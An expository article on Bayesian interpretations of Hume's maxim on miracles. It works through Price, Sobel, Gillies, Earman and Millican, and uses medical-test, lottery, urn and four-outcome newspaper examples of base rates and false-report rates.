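# Bayesian readings of Hume's maxim on miracles

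## Hume's maxim and the probability theory needed to read it

David Hume proposed in *Of Miracles*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), that we should believe a report of a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous than the event it reports. He offered this maxim as a check on superstition. He did not use the mathematical theory of probability, which some of his contemporaries were developing. Since the 1980s, philosophers have used that theory to restate the maxim, but they disagree about what the maxim means and whether it is true. Their readings are Bayesian, meaning that they treat probabilities as degrees of belief that we revise in light of evidence. The approach is named after the minister Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject was published posthumously in 1763.

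Hume's maxim is that "no testimony is sufficient to establish a miracle ...". In the second half, he adds that even when testimony meets this condition, the arguments on the two sides partly destroy each other, and we may be only as confident as the stronger one allows after we subtract the weaker.

### Proof against proof

Hume holds that experience is our only guide to matters of fact and that a wise person fits belief to the evidence. Mixed experience yields what he calls a "probability". We are doubtful when a hundred cases favour an outcome and fifty go against it, but fairly sure when only one goes against it. Extensive experience without any exception yields a "proof", by which Hume means an argument from past experience, not a mathematical proof. Such arguments convince us that all people die or that lead will not hang unsupported in the air.

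Hume treats testimony the same way. He says that we trust witnesses because we have found that reports usually agree with the facts, and that our trust should vary with the number of witnesses, their character, their manner and their interest in the matter. A miracle, which Hume defines as a violation of the laws of nature, has uniform experience against it. The sudden death of a healthy man is unusual, but people have often seen it happen, whereas Hume writes that nobody in any age or country has observed a dead man come to life.

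There is therefore a proof against every miracle. Hume then supposes testimony so good that it too amounts to a proof. The result is "proof against proof, of which the strongest must prevail", though the stronger proof is weakened in proportion to the strength of the other. From this he concludes his maxim. In the second part of the essay he withdraws the supposition, arguing that no miracle has ever had testimony that good.

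The context suggests that to "establish" a miracle, in Hume's maxim, is to make it more probable than not, rather than certain. Just after stating the maxim, Hume imagines someone telling him that a dead man was restored to life. He considers "whether it be more probable" that the speaker deceives or is mistaken, or that the event really happened, and he rejects the greater miracle. Those are the only two possibilities, so the more probable one has a probability above one half. The second half of the maxim, which mentions a reduced assurance, would also make little sense if establishing a miracle meant making it certain. The philosopher of science John Earman, a fierce critic of the essay, uses the same threshold of one half in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). The Hume scholar Peter Millican defends Hume against much of Earman's attack in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, but agrees with him about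 the threshold.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Let M be the proposition that the miracle (or any other reported event) occurred, and t the proposition that someone testified to it. P(M) is the prior probability of the event, before we take the testimony into account. P(M|t) is its posterior probability, given the testimony. The testimony establishes M if P(M|t) > 1/2.

By definition, P(M|t) is the probability of M and t together, divided by P(t). The same holds for P(not-M|t). If we divide the first by the second, P(t) drops out and leaves Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

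P(M|t) / P(not-M|t) = [P(M) / P(not-M)] × [P(t|M) / P(t|not-M)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the testimony if the event M happened, divided by its probability if M did not happen. The denominator, P(t|not-M), is the false-report rate, which is the probability that someone reports this particular event although it never occurred. If a witness would tell the same story either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the testimony does not change the odds. Testimony can establish M only if the likelihood ratio is larger than the prior odds against M.

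### A test for a rare condition

Millican's *'Hume's Theorem' Concerning Miracles* (1993) applies this reasoning to a medical test. A genetic condition afflicts one person in a million, and the test for it is right 99.9% of the time, both for people who have the condition and for people who do not. Fred, a hypochondriac, tests positive. How likely is it that he has the condition?

Here M is the proposition that Fred has the condition, and t is the positive result. The prior odds are 1 to 999,999. The likelihood ratio is 0.999 divided by 0.001, or 999. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 999 to 999,999, or 1 to 1,001. The probability that Fred has the condition is therefore 1 in 1,002.

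Counting people gives the same answer. Suppose a billion people take the test. A thousand of them have the condition, and 999 of those test positive. Of the 999,999,000 who do not have it, one in a thousand also tests positive, which makes 999,999 false positives. Fred is one of 1,000,998 people who test positive, and only 999 of them have the condition. His result raised the probability that he has it almost a thousandfold, from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

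Millican put the question to groups of students and others. They overwhelmingly thought that Fred had good reason to be frightened, and typically put his chance of having the condition at 99.9%. They mistook the probability of a positive result if he has the condition, which is 99.9%, for the probability that he has the condition if the result is positive. Psychologists call this the base-rate fallacy, where the base rate is the frequency of the condition in the population. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made it famous with their experiments on judgment, including examples in a widely read 1974 article. Millican summarises their findings as showing that people assessing evidence for an event typically ignore the event's initial probability and go by how likely the evidence would be if the event were real.

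Hume's maxim would have helped Fred. He only needs to compare how surprising a mistake by this kind of test would be with how surprising the disease would be. The mistake is less surprising, because the test errs once in a thousand times and the disease strikes once in a million. Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, adds that the maxim gives the exact threshold, since a positive result would make the disease more probable than not if more than 0.1% of people had it. This match between error rate and threshold depends on the test having only two possible answers and the same error rate for both, which is seldom true of witnesses.

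Millican credits Hume with spotting the base-rate fallacy more than two centuries before psychologists did. That seems fair on the basic point, since Hume saw that the usual reliability of a source does not settle how far to believe a particular report. But Hume tells us to subtract the weaker evidence from the stronger, whereas Bayes' theorem multiplies. The two can be reconciled on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition and subtraction. On that scale, Fred's test carries about 3 units of evidence (a factor of a thousand) against an improbability of about 6 (a factor of a million), which leaves him 3 units short of even odds. Hume did not have such a scale in mind, though, since his own examples subtract numbers of cases.

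### Is the prior probability of a miracle zero?

Fred's base rate comes from counting patients. By Hume's account, the count for resurrections is zero. If we also set the prior probability to zero, the odds stay at zero under the odds form of Bayes' theorem, whatever anyone testifies. The exception that the maxim introduces with "unless" could then never apply.

Earman accuses Hume of this mistake. He begins with the straight rule of induction, under which the probability that the next A will be a B is m/n if m of the n As observed so far were Bs. After uniform experience that probability is 1. Earman attributes to Hume a stronger rule, on which a long enough uniform run gives a probability of 1 to the law that all As are Bs. A miracle is an exception to such a law, so under this rule its probability is "flatly zero". As evidence, Earman cites Hume's description of proofs as arguments that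 leave no room for doubt, and a 1761 letter in which Hume told the Scottish minister Hugh Blair that the proof against a miracle is "full and certain when taken alone".

Earman argues that such a rule would stifle science. Physicists have observed enormous numbers of protons and never verified that one decayed, yet they spend time and money on experiments to detect proton decay. This would make no sense if they gave decay zero probability. Earman (1993) also points out in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles* that someone who assigns zero probability to a possible event can be led by that assignment into a bet that may lose and can never win.

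Richard Price, the minister who arranged the publication of Bayes's essay, had already objected to Hume along these lines in the 1760s. (His better-known objection concerns newspaper reports of lottery results.) Price imagined throwing a solid of unknown make-up a million times and getting the same face every time. Even then, he held, the same result on the next throw would be probable, not certain. According to Earman, if we start, as Bayes did, by treating every possible value of the unknown chance as equally likely, the probability that the next trial will match n uniform trials before it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After a million throws that is 1,000,001/1,000,002, so the chance of a different face is about one in a million.

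On Bayes's assumption, the probability that the next r trials will all agree with n uniform trials is (n + 1)/(n + r + 1), which shrinks towards zero as r grows. No finite amount of experience, then, gives any positive probability to the claim that a law will hold for ever. Price accepted this. Earman notes with some amusement that it makes an eventual exception to every law, and so a miracle in Hume's sense, a certainty. He does not think that rationality binds us to Bayes's assumption, and a different one can avoid giving zero probability to either the law or an exception. If we reserve a probability of one half for the hypothesis that the law has no exceptions and spread the other half evenly, as Bayes did, then after a million uniform trials the law has a probability of 1,000,001/1,000,002, and an exception on the next trial has a probability of about one in a trillion. This last figure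 depends on how much we reserved at the start, but no finite run of experience reduces it to zero.

Earman uses Hume's letter to Blair to support the zero reading, on which Hume gives miracles a probability of 0. Millican replies by quoting the rest of the sentence, which Earman left out. After calling the proof against a miracle full and certain, Hume adds "but there are degrees of this species" and explains that a stronger proof overcomes a weaker one. These words fit the zero reading badly, because a probability of 1 does not come in degrees. The phrase "proof against proof" fits it no better. If the proof from experience made the miracle's probability 0 and the proof from testimony made it 1, the two would contradict each other and there would be nothing to weigh.

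Earman does quote the missing words several pages later, and he treats them as a damaging concession. If proofs have degrees and we weigh them by the rules of probability, uniform experience can give a law only a very high probability, short of 1. A miracle then differs from a marvel only in degree, and Earman wonders why testimony should be able to establish marvels but not miracles. The letter favours Millican's reading of Hume. Earman's consequence still follows, but it does little harm to Hume's argument as Millican reads it, since Millican takes the argument for the maxim to treat a miracle as just an extreme case of an improbable event.

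Some readers distinguish more sharply between proof and probability. Don Garrett, another Hume scholar, defends Hume by arguing that a proof completely eliminates any competing probabilities. Millican answers that a believer in miracles can reasonably reject this principle, because it assumes that evidence for a law of nature outweighs all other evidence. He would also expect enough merely probable arguments for the same conclusion to outweigh a single proof.

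The sharper line can be drawn mathematically without setting the prior at zero. Jordan Howard Sobel, in *On the evidence of testimony for miracles* (1987), assigned infinitesimal probabilities to miracles that have a proof against them and no proof in their favour. An infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. Infinitesimal odds multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio remain infinitesimal, so testimony with an ordinary false-report rate, however small, could never establish such a miracle. Only testimony with an infinitesimal false-report rate could offset such a low prior, which is one way to picture a contest of proof against proof.

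An infinitesimal prior captures something in Hume's language, but it has most of the problems of a zero prior. Every particle detector has some finite rate of error, so a physicist with an infinitesimal prior for proton decay could never come to believe in it from a detector's readings. By contrast, *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* reports that Rodney Holder and Earman both use Bayesian analysis to argue that testimony can in principle overcome any finite prior, however low.

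Most later writers in the debate therefore assume a prior that is tiny but above zero. Earman uses one in a hundred million for illustration. Nobody has measured such a figure, and Bayesians disagree about whether anything beyond the rules of probability constrains the prior. With Earman's figure, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 99,999,999 for the miracle to be more likely than not. Even if the witness were certain to report a real miracle, the probability of the same report without one would have to be below about one in a hundred million. A source as good as Fred's test would raise the probability of the miracle only to about one in 100,000.

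## Four translations of the maxim and how they fare

If the prior probability of a miracle is tiny but not zero, testimony could in principle establish one, and Hume's maxim is his account of how strong that testimony would have to be. The philosophers who translate the maxim into probability theory mostly read "more miraculous" as "less probable". With one half as the threshold for establishing an event, the maxim then has this form:

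If P(M|t) > 1/2, then the event is more probable than the falsehood of the testimony.

The four translations differ on which two probabilities the second half of the maxim compares. The probability of the event could be its prior or its posterior, and the probability that the testimony is false can be expressed in several ways.

Hume's "unless" introduces a necessary condition, one that testimony must meet to establish a miracle. A condition is sufficient if testimony that meets it always establishes the miracle. We can use probability theory to determine whether a proposed condition is necessary, sufficient or both, but whether Hume meant that condition has to be judged from his text.

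### Price: the prior against the posterior

The oldest of the four translations comes from Richard Price, who thought the maxim was false. He insisted that the improbability of the event must be the improbability it had before anyone testified to it, so one side of the comparison is P(M). He was less clear about the other side. Earman thinks that Price's text fits best with the probability that the event did not happen, given the testimony:

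P(M) > P(not-M|t)

In Price's counterexample, a source tells us the truth ten times for every time it deceives us. He assumed that a report from such a source gives any event a probability of 10/11. If the event has a prior of one in a million, then P(not-M|t) is 1/11, far more than one in a million, so the condition fails. Yet the testimony has made the event ten times as likely as not.

Price's belief that a source is as reliable about any particular report as it usually is is questionable, but the counterexample does not depend on it. By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, any testimony with a likelihood ratio of 9,999,990 would raise the event's probability from one in a million to 10/11. The condition is too strict because it counts the event's improbability twice. P(not-M|t) already depends on the prior, and the condition then compares it with the prior. An event with a prior of one in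 a million would need a posterior above 999,999 in a million to meet the condition.

Even so, Gosiewski (2024), in *Hume's Maxim and Accepting Testimonies of Miracles*, returns to Price's condition as the most faithful translation and treats it as both necessary and sufficient. He thinks that Hume compares the falsehood of the testimony with the miracle's probability independent of that testimony, P(M), and that P(not-M|t) is the natural measure of falsehood for a particular report.

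Gosiewski gives the example of an event with a prior probability of 0.1. A witness always reports the event if it happens and has a 1% chance of reporting it if it does not. P(not-M|t) is then about 0.08, so the condition holds. But if we raise the false-report rate to 5%, P(not-M|t) rises to about 0.31 and the condition fails, even though the event has a probability of 0.69 given the testimony. Gosiewski accepts that the condition is too strict and blames Hume's maxim rather than the translation. Hume may have been wrong, but this translation commits him to a rule that fails for quite ordinary testimony, which is a reason to look for another that fits his words as well.

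Earman also considers whether Price meant P(M) > P(t|not-M), which compares the prior with the false-report rate. This condition is not strictly necessary either. Suppose an event has a prior of 0.4, and a witness always reports it if it happens and half the time if it does not. The report raises the event's probability to 0.57, even though the prior of 0.4 is below the false-report rate of 0.5. But for very improbable events the condition comes close to being necessary, and Millican later used it to repair the maxim.

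### Sobel and Gillies: the chance of a false report in advance

In separate papers published in 1991, Jordan Howard Sobel and the philosopher of science Donald Gillies proposed a different condition:

P(M) > P(t and not-M)

The right-hand side is the probability, judged before anyone has spoken, that someone will testify to M and that M will not have happened. Sobel called the result "Hume's Theorem", and it is indeed a theorem. The proof takes two steps:

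1. If P(M|t) > 1/2, then P(M|t) > P(not-M|t). Multiplying both sides by P(t) gives P(t and M) > P(t and not-M).
2. M is at least as probable as t and M together, so P(M) > P(t and not-M).

The condition is therefore necessary. Millican invented Psychic Sam to show that it is not sufficient. Sam is a fraud who advertises predictions of local lottery results in many newspapers, hoping that people will overlook his failures and that one success will make his name. You buy the last ticket sold in the Little Puddleton lottery, number 3,247 of the 9,999 available, so your chance of winning is 1 in 3,247. The chance that Sam names your ticket as the winner is only about 1 in 9,999, and the chance that he names it and is wrong is slightly smaller. Sobel's condition therefore holds. But Sam is guessing, so he is as likely to name your number if it loses as if it wins. The likelihood ratio is 1, and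 his prediction leaves your chance of winning at 1 in 3,247.

Sam's prediction meets the condition only because he was unlikely to pick that number. Any testimony less probable in advance than the event it reports will meet the condition, however worthless it is.

This matters because Hume seems to have wanted a sufficient condition as well as a necessary one. If the falsehood of the testimony would be more miraculous than the event, he writes, "then, and not till then, can he pretend to command my belief or opinion". Millican finds the same implication in two of Hume's other remarks in that paragraph, that the superior argument gives us some assurance "even in that case" and that he always rejects the greater miracle. Sobel saw the problem and offered P(t and M) > P(t and not-M), which is both necessary and sufficient. But he presented it as an improvement on Hume, and P(t and M) is hardly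 what anyone would mean by the probability of the miracle.

The way Sobel and Gillies express falsehood is also a problem. P(t and not-M) equals P(t) multiplied by P(not-M|t), so it depends on how likely the witness was to say anything about the matter. Earman thinks this likelihood has nothing to do with whether the testimony is false, and Millican points out that Hume never discusses it. Hume starts from testimony that someone has already given. Once we know it has been given, P(t) is 1 and the right-hand side becomes P(not-M|t). Sobel answered by applying the maxim to the probabilities as they stood just before we learned of the testimony, but Millican finds no basis for this in Hume's essay.

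Hume's text offers Sobel and Gillies some support. At the start of the essay's second part, Hume says he has so far supposed that the testimony's falsehood would be "a real prodigy". Earman concedes that this suits their condition better than his own. If "prodigy" meant a very low value of P(not-M|t), the miracle would already be established, and Hume would have nothing left to weigh.

### Earman and Millican in 1993: the two posteriors

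Earman and Millican independently arrived at a simpler translation in 1993. Since we know that the witness has testified, they reasoned, both probabilities should take the testimony into account:

P(M|t) > P(not-M|t)

These two probabilities add up to 1, so the first is larger exactly when it exceeds 1/2. The condition is therefore necessary and sufficient for the testimony to establish the event. It also fits the question Hume asks himself about the dead man restored to life, because he asks it after hearing the report.

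The translation is always correct because it has almost no content. It amounts to saying that if testimony makes a miracle more likely than not, then it makes the miracle more likely than not. In his 1993 article, Earman counted this as a virtue, since Hume had called the maxim general, but in his 2000 book he called the first half of the maxim an "unhelpful tautology". George Campbell, a Scottish minister who published a reply to Hume in 1762, had similarly called the maxim "a most certain truth, though at the same time the least significant".

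One could answer that the maxim teaches us to demand extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims. Earman replies that the deist Peter Annet, a critic of the resurrection story, had already written this, and that Hume's opponents agreed. They thought they had such evidence, and the maxim alone could not show that they didn't.

Millican admitted in 1993 that the formula was nearly a tautology but defended it as a useful check. On his account, Hume was urging people to weigh the evidence for miracles in terms of probabilities, not announcing a theorem to people who already did so. The example of the medical test for a rare condition shows that most people need this advice.

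But the example does not really support the formula. Fred corrects his mistake by comparing the test's error rate with the frequency of the disease, and neither is a posterior probability. To apply the 1993 formula, he would have to compare the probability that he has the disease with the probability that he does not, both given the positive result. Once he knew those probabilities, he would have his answer and would not need a maxim. Millican noticed this difficulty in a footnote to the same paper. He suggested that when Hume wrote of testimony "of such a kind", he meant the manner and circumstances of the testimony rather than its content. Millican later based his own reading on this suggestion.

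### Millican's later view: kinds of testimony

The three translations above are token readings, which concern the probability of one particular piece of testimony. Millican now defends a type reading, which concerns the typical reliability of a kind of testimony. He illustrates the distinction with the word "error", which has five letters if we count every occurrence (tokens) but three if we count different letters (types).

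On this reading, f is the chance that testimony of a given kind is false, and m is the prior probability of the event, P(M). The kind of testimony depends on the number and character of the witnesses, how they speak and similar features, but not on the event they report. Millican's derivation of the maxim relies on what he calls Hume's Independence Assumption, that each kind of testimony has a typical chance of being false, whatever event it reports. The derivation also assumes that the witness must either assert or deny that M happened, so there is only one way to be wrong.

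A witness can then report M in two ways. M may happen and the witness reports it truly, which has a probability of m(1 − f). Or M may not happen and the witness reports it falsely, which has a probability of (1 − m)f. The report makes M more probable than not if the first is larger:

m(1 − f) > (1 − m)f

Multiplying out gives m − mf > f − mf. The two products cancel, leaving

m > f

Testimony of this kind therefore establishes the event only if its chance of being false is smaller than the event's prior probability. Gosiewski objects that this condition, like Sobel's, is necessary but not sufficient. Millican writes it as a one-way implication, but every step of the algebra also works in reverse, so given Millican's assumptions the condition is also sufficient, as Hume's "then, and not till then" requires.

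Millican's main evidence is the passage that leads up to the maxim. Hume lists the features of witnesses that affect our trust, then adds the unusualness of the event as another thing that can weaken testimony. But he immediately weighs unusualness against everything that speaks for the witnesses. And when he sets proof against proof, the testimony that amounts to a proof is "considered apart and in itself".

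According to Millican, this refutes the translation that he and Earman proposed in 1993. Hume weighs two things that each have their own strength, and he reaches a verdict only by comparing them. But P(M|t) and P(not-M|t) each already take into account both the testimony and the improbability of the event. In his later chapter, Millican adds that a maxim about posteriors would require us to believe whichever side is more likely without giving us a way to find out which that is.

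Nygaard (2021) makes a similar point against Earman in *The Failure of Mathematical Formulations of Hume's Maxim*. Hume spends much of the first part of his essay arguing that miracles are extremely improbable, and he calls the maxim the "plain consequence" of what he has argued. If the maxim were only about posteriors, it would be just as true of common events, and the preceding argument would be irrelevant. Together, these points make a strong case that Hume did not mean the 1993 formula, although one of his sentences about the dead man fits it well.

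Nygaard also argues that the type reading is invalid. His example is a virus that infects 2% of a population. A test for it detects 90% of infections and clears 99% of uninfected people. Among 10,000 people there would be 180 true positives and 98 false ones, so about 35% of positive results are wrong. Nygaard therefore sets f at 0.35. This is much larger than m, which is 0.02, yet a positive result is almost twice as likely to be right as wrong.

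This f is the share of positive results that are wrong, or P(not-M|t), so the example refutes Price's condition rather than Millican's. For Millican, f is the chance that the test errs whatever the facts are. This test misses 10% of infections but gives a false alarm for only 1% of healthy people, so it has no single error rate and the Independence Assumption does not hold. If we take its overall error rate as the nearest substitute, f is 0.0118, which is less than 0.02, and Millican's condition gives the right verdict. Nygaard mentions this figure in a note, but replies that we really want to know the share of positive results that are wrong, and that once we know it we need not compare it with anything. That is true, but the maxim could help people who have only an error rate and a base rate and do not yet know that share.

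Gosiewski's main objection is that any sorting of testimony into kinds is arbitrary. Five fully credible witnesses might form one kind and five half-credible witnesses another, but nothing determines how many grades of credibility to recognise. This makes it hard to put a number on f. It is a weaker objection to the type reading as an account of Hume, who openly bases our trust in testimony on our experience of different kinds of witness and report.

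The Independence Assumption is a more serious weakness. Millican thinks that Hume, like Price, relied on it, but Millican himself rejects it and has revised the maxim to do without it. His type reading thus gives Hume a maxim that fits the text and is not trivial, but holds only in a limited range of cases.

### "Deducting the inferior"

The second half of the maxim, which limits our assurance to what remains "after deducting the inferior", has given translators even more trouble. Earman thinks this deduction is illicit double counting, because the posterior P(M|t) already reflects the evidence on both sides. If the posterior is 10/11, we should be 10/11 confident that the event happened, without deducting anything further.

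Sobel did not find a subtraction that worked either. In a 2003 passage that Gosiewski quotes, he despairs of finding symbols that would make Hume's words come out right. He instead calculates the posterior as P(t and M) divided by the sum of P(t and M) and P(t and not-M), and Gosiewski does much the same. This is Bayes' theorem, which gives the correct probability but involves no subtraction.

Millican (2003), in *Hume, miracles, and probabilities*, takes up Earman's challenge. He suggests that Hume was not measuring assurance on the modern scale, which runs from 0 to 1. If p is the weight in favour of an event and n is the weight against it, Millican defines the event's credibility as

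(p − n) / (p + n)

Credibility is 1 when all the weight is in favour, 0 when the two sides balance and −1 when all the weight is against. We convert it into an ordinary probability by adding 1 and dividing by 2.

Suppose a miracle has a prior probability m of 3 in a billion, and testimony of the kind we have is false with a probability f of 1 in a billion. The testimony meets Millican's condition, because f is smaller than m. With p at 3 and n at 1, the credibility is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. Bayes' theorem gives practically the same answer, because when m and f are this small, the odds of m(1 − f) to (1 − m)f are almost exactly m to f, or 3 to 1.

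The first half of the maxim establishes which side is heavier and the second half by how much, so the subtraction in this calculation does not repeat the earlier weighing. The measure also suits Hume's numerical examples. A hundred cases against fifty give a credibility of 1/3 and a probability of 2/3, while a hundred against one give a credibility of 0.98 and a probability of 0.99.

The charge of double counting is weak even on Earman's own translation. If p is P(M|t) and n is P(not-M|t), then p + n is 1 and the credibility is p − n. A posterior of 10/11 therefore gives a credibility of 9/11. Hume could be describing that margin without asking anyone to lower the posterior.

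It is harder to say whether Hume had such a scale in mind. Gosiewski finds the proposal rather complicated and thinks it goes beyond what Hume wrote, which is fair, since Hume gives no formula. Nygaard would do without mathematics and picture a pair of scales. If there are 1,000 units of persuasion for the testimony and 999 against it, a single unit decides the matter, and our confidence should depend on that unit's size relative to the total weight. But that ratio is (1,000 − 999)/(1,000 + 999), which is Millican's formula.

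## Does an event's improbability weaken testimony for it?

Under Hume's maxim, we weigh testimony for an event against the event's improbability. This makes sense only if improbability counts against testimony, and Hume thought it did. He wrote that the evidence from testimony shrinks "in proportion as the fact is more or less unusual", and he quoted the Roman saying "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato", which means that even a man with Cato's reputation for honesty cannot make a sufficiently incredible story believable.

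Richard Price argued in his *Four Dissertations* (1767) that an event's improbability does not weaken testimony for it. He reasoned that testimony is false only when witnesses intend to deceive or are mistaken, and that an event's improbability is neither of these. If a witness has no motive to deceive and is wrong one time in ten, then according to Price her testimony "would communicate its own probability to every event reported by it". Anything she reports would have a probability of 0.9, however improbable it was before she spoke.

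Price's best evidence is that we accept ordinary facts on slight testimony, even though nearly all of them are extremely improbable until someone reports them. For example, we do not trust a newspaper's report of a winning lottery number any less when the lottery has more tickets. Millican notes that Joseph Butler had raised the same problem in 1736, before Hume's essay appeared, and that George Campbell raised it in 1762.

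### Reliability and credibility

Owen (1987), in *Hume versus Price on miracles and prior probabilities*, interprets the dispute between Hume and Price as an early version of the modern debate about the base-rate fallacy. He distinguishes a witness's reliability, P(t|M), the probability that she reports the event if it happens, from the credibility of her testimony, P(M|t), the posterior probability that the event happened given her report. Owen sides with Hume, whom he considers a good proto-Bayesian, because Hume held that credibility depends on the event's prior probability as well as the witness's reliability. Sobel also answered Price, in *On the evidence of testimony for miracles*, which appeared in the same journal issue.

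Millican argues that Price moves from how often a witness is wrong to how probable her report makes the event, as if they were the same, in the passage about the witness who errs one time in ten. Fred's test for a rare genetic condition shows why the difference matters. The test is wrong equally often for people with and without the condition, but because the condition is rare, almost all of its positive results are wrong and almost none of its negative results are.

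But this does not answer the lottery example. A particular ticket's chance of winning can be as small as we like, yet we are right to believe a fallible newspaper's report that it won. Reliability and prior probability alone cannot explain why, because Bayes' theorem also requires the false-report rate, P(t|not-M). Price's example depends on how that rate behaves.

### The lottery and the urn

Earman uses two cases that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace analysed in 1814 to judge between Hume and Price. In both cases, the witness is wrong one time in ten.

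In the first case, a lottery has 1,000 tickets and the witness announces that number 79 has won. The prior odds that it won are 1 to 999. If 79 did win, she says so with a probability of 0.9. If another number won, she makes a mistake with a probability of 0.1, and she could mistakenly name any of the 999 losing numbers. If she is equally likely to name each of them, the chance that she wrongly names 79 is 0.1/999, or about one in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1/999, which is 8,991, so the posterior odds are 8,991 to 999, or 9 to 1. The probability that 79 won is therefore 0.9, as Price said.

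The number of tickets makes no difference. With N tickets, the prior odds are 1 to N − 1 and the likelihood ratio is 9 × (N − 1), so N − 1 cancels out. A bigger lottery makes 79 less likely to win, but it also makes a mistaken report of 79 less likely by the same factor.

Philip Dawid and Donald Gillies made the same assumption about newspapers in *A Bayesian Analysis of Hume's Argument Concerning Miracles* (1989). As Earman describes their model, a newspaper that prints a wrong number is equally likely to print any wrong number. He suggests that it would be more realistic for the newspaper to swap two digits or get one wrong. This need not change the result. Suppose the tickets run from 00000 to 99999 and every error replaces one randomly chosen digit with a different random digit. Only 45 other winning numbers could then lead to a false report of 11,423, but each is much more likely to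 do so than if all wrong numbers were equally likely, and the two effects cancel. The report is still as credible as the newspaper is reliable. Price's result requires only that errors do not favour the reported number overall.

This no longer holds if the witness's false reports favor 79. Laplace imagined a witness with an interest in announcing 79, and Earman suggests that she might have made a side bet on it. In the extreme case, she names 79 every time she misreports. The probability that she reports 79 when another number won is then 0.1 instead of 0.1/999, so the likelihood ratio drops from 8,991 to 9, and the probability that 79 won is only 1 in 112.

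Laplace's second case gives the same figure with an honest witness. An urn contains one white ball and 999 black ones. Someone draws a ball at random, and the witness, who mistakes the colour one time in ten, says that it is white. On average, 10,000 draws produce 10 white balls, of which she correctly reports 9, and 9,990 black balls, of which she reports 999 as white. Only 9 of her 1,008 reports of "white" are true, or 1 in 112. If the urn held one white ball and one black ball, the same report would have a 0.9 probability of being true.

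Adding black balls makes a white one less probable, but the false-report rate, the chance that the witness mistakes black for white, stays at 0.1. The likelihood ratio therefore stays at 9 while the prior odds shrink. In the lottery, the false-report rate shrinks along with the prior. Millican points out that the urn would behave more like the lottery if the witness wrongly believed that every ball had a different colour. Her mistakes would then spread over many colours, so the more balls there were, the less likely she would be to say "white" in error.

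Price was therefore wrong about the urn, and Hume's principle fails in the lottery. Price did concede that an event's improbability can affect how credible testimony for it is, chiefly because extraordinary stories tempt people to deceive. But he conceded too little, since Earman finds the same weakening of testimony in the urn case whether the witness misperceives the colour or lies about it.

The urn also shows what is right in the saying about Cato. For any witness who might err or lie, even Cato, we can add enough black balls to make a report of a white one unbelievable. But however many black balls there are, we should believe the same report from a sufficiently reliable witness, so no possible story is too improbable for every conceivable witness.

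Earman thinks that whether miracles are more like the lottery or the urn depends on the details. Suppose someone reports that a man walked across a lake. If the only alternative is an empty lake, which always looks the same, the case resembles the urn. If the alternatives look different from one another, as an empty lake differs from a man hanging by invisible wires from a balloon, it could resemble the lottery. Still, the urn seems the better model for most miracles. When further experience confirms a law of nature, an exception to it becomes less probable, but people do not become less likely to imagine or invent one.

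Some philosophers have raised a different kind of case, in which a man named Henry tells one tall story after another and loses all credibility. *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* argues that the number of stories is crucial. Each story can support only the event it describes, but together they all support the hypothesis that Henry is a liar. A report of a single event, however improbable, lacks this accumulation of evidence, so Henry's case gives no reason to abandon the Bayesian calculation.

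### A draw with four outcomes

The lottery is also a problem for Hume's maxim if we read the maxim as comparing an event's prior probability with the usual error rate of a kind of testimony. Millican reads Hume this way and uses a simpler example to measure how far the maxim goes wrong.

A newspaper reports a daily draw with four possible outcomes, A, B, C and D. Each is 100 times less likely than the one before. The newspaper is right 97% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly, so it prints each of the three wrong outcomes 1% of the time. Millican works out what to expect from 101,010,100 draws:

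| Outcome | Share of draws | Share of its reports that are true | Error rate at which a report is about as likely true as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 99.99% | – |
| B | 0.99% | 49.24% | 3% |
| C | 0.0099% | 0.95% | 0.03% |
| D | 0.000099% | under 0.01% | 0.0003% |

Hume is right that, in general, an event's improbability weakens testimony for it. The newspaper is equally reliable about all four outcomes, but its report of a rarer outcome is less credible. As in the lottery, its errors are spread evenly over the wrong outcomes, but here there are always three of them, so a rarer outcome is no less likely to be falsely reported.

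Hume's threshold is too strict by a factor of three, though. A newspaper with a 3% error rate can establish an event with a prior of about 1%, whereas the maxim implies that the prior must be above 3%. The threshold is too high by the same factor further down the table. It would be right only if every error were a false report of the outcome in question, but only a third of the errors are.

This factor can be much larger, and in a lottery with 1,000 tickets it is 999. Millican also gives the example of a BBC radio announcement in April 1967 that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence stopped all the leading horses. Even if only 5% of such announcements contained a mistake, a mistake would be far more likely than this horse winning in this way. Under the maxim, listeners should not have believed the announcement. But they were right to believe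 it, because the BBC would hardly have made this particular mistake if a favourite had won an ordinary race.

### The revised maxim

We could try to repair the maxim by counting the ways in which a report can be false. Millican doubts that this would work in general, because there may be a huge variety of possible errors with very different probabilities. He instead replaces the general error rate with the false-report rate for the event in question. On his revised maxim, testimony can establish an improbable event only if

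P(M) > P(t|not-M)

The maxim no longer asks how often this kind of witness is wrong. It asks how likely this very report would be if the event had not happened. Millican derives it with a side condition, that the event is no more probable than the witness's failing to report it if it did happen. In symbols, P(M) is no greater than P(not-t|M). The proof is short:

1. If the testimony establishes M, the odds form of Bayes' theorem gives P(M) × P(t|M) > P(not-M) × P(t|not-M).
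2. P(not-t|M) equals 1 − P(t|M), so the side condition implies that P(t|M) is no greater than 1 − P(M), which is P(not-M).
3. We can therefore replace P(t|M) in step 1 with P(not-M), which is at least as large. This gives P(M) × P(not-M) > P(not-M) × P(t|not-M).
4. Dividing both sides by P(not-M) leaves P(M) > P(t|not-M).

The revised maxim gives the correct result in all the cases above. In the lottery, the prior of 1 in 1,000 exceeds the false-report rate of about 1 in 10,000. In the urn, the prior is far below the false-report rate of 1 in 10. In the four-outcome draw, B's prior of 0.99% is just below its false-report rate of 1%, which fits its posterior of 49.24%.

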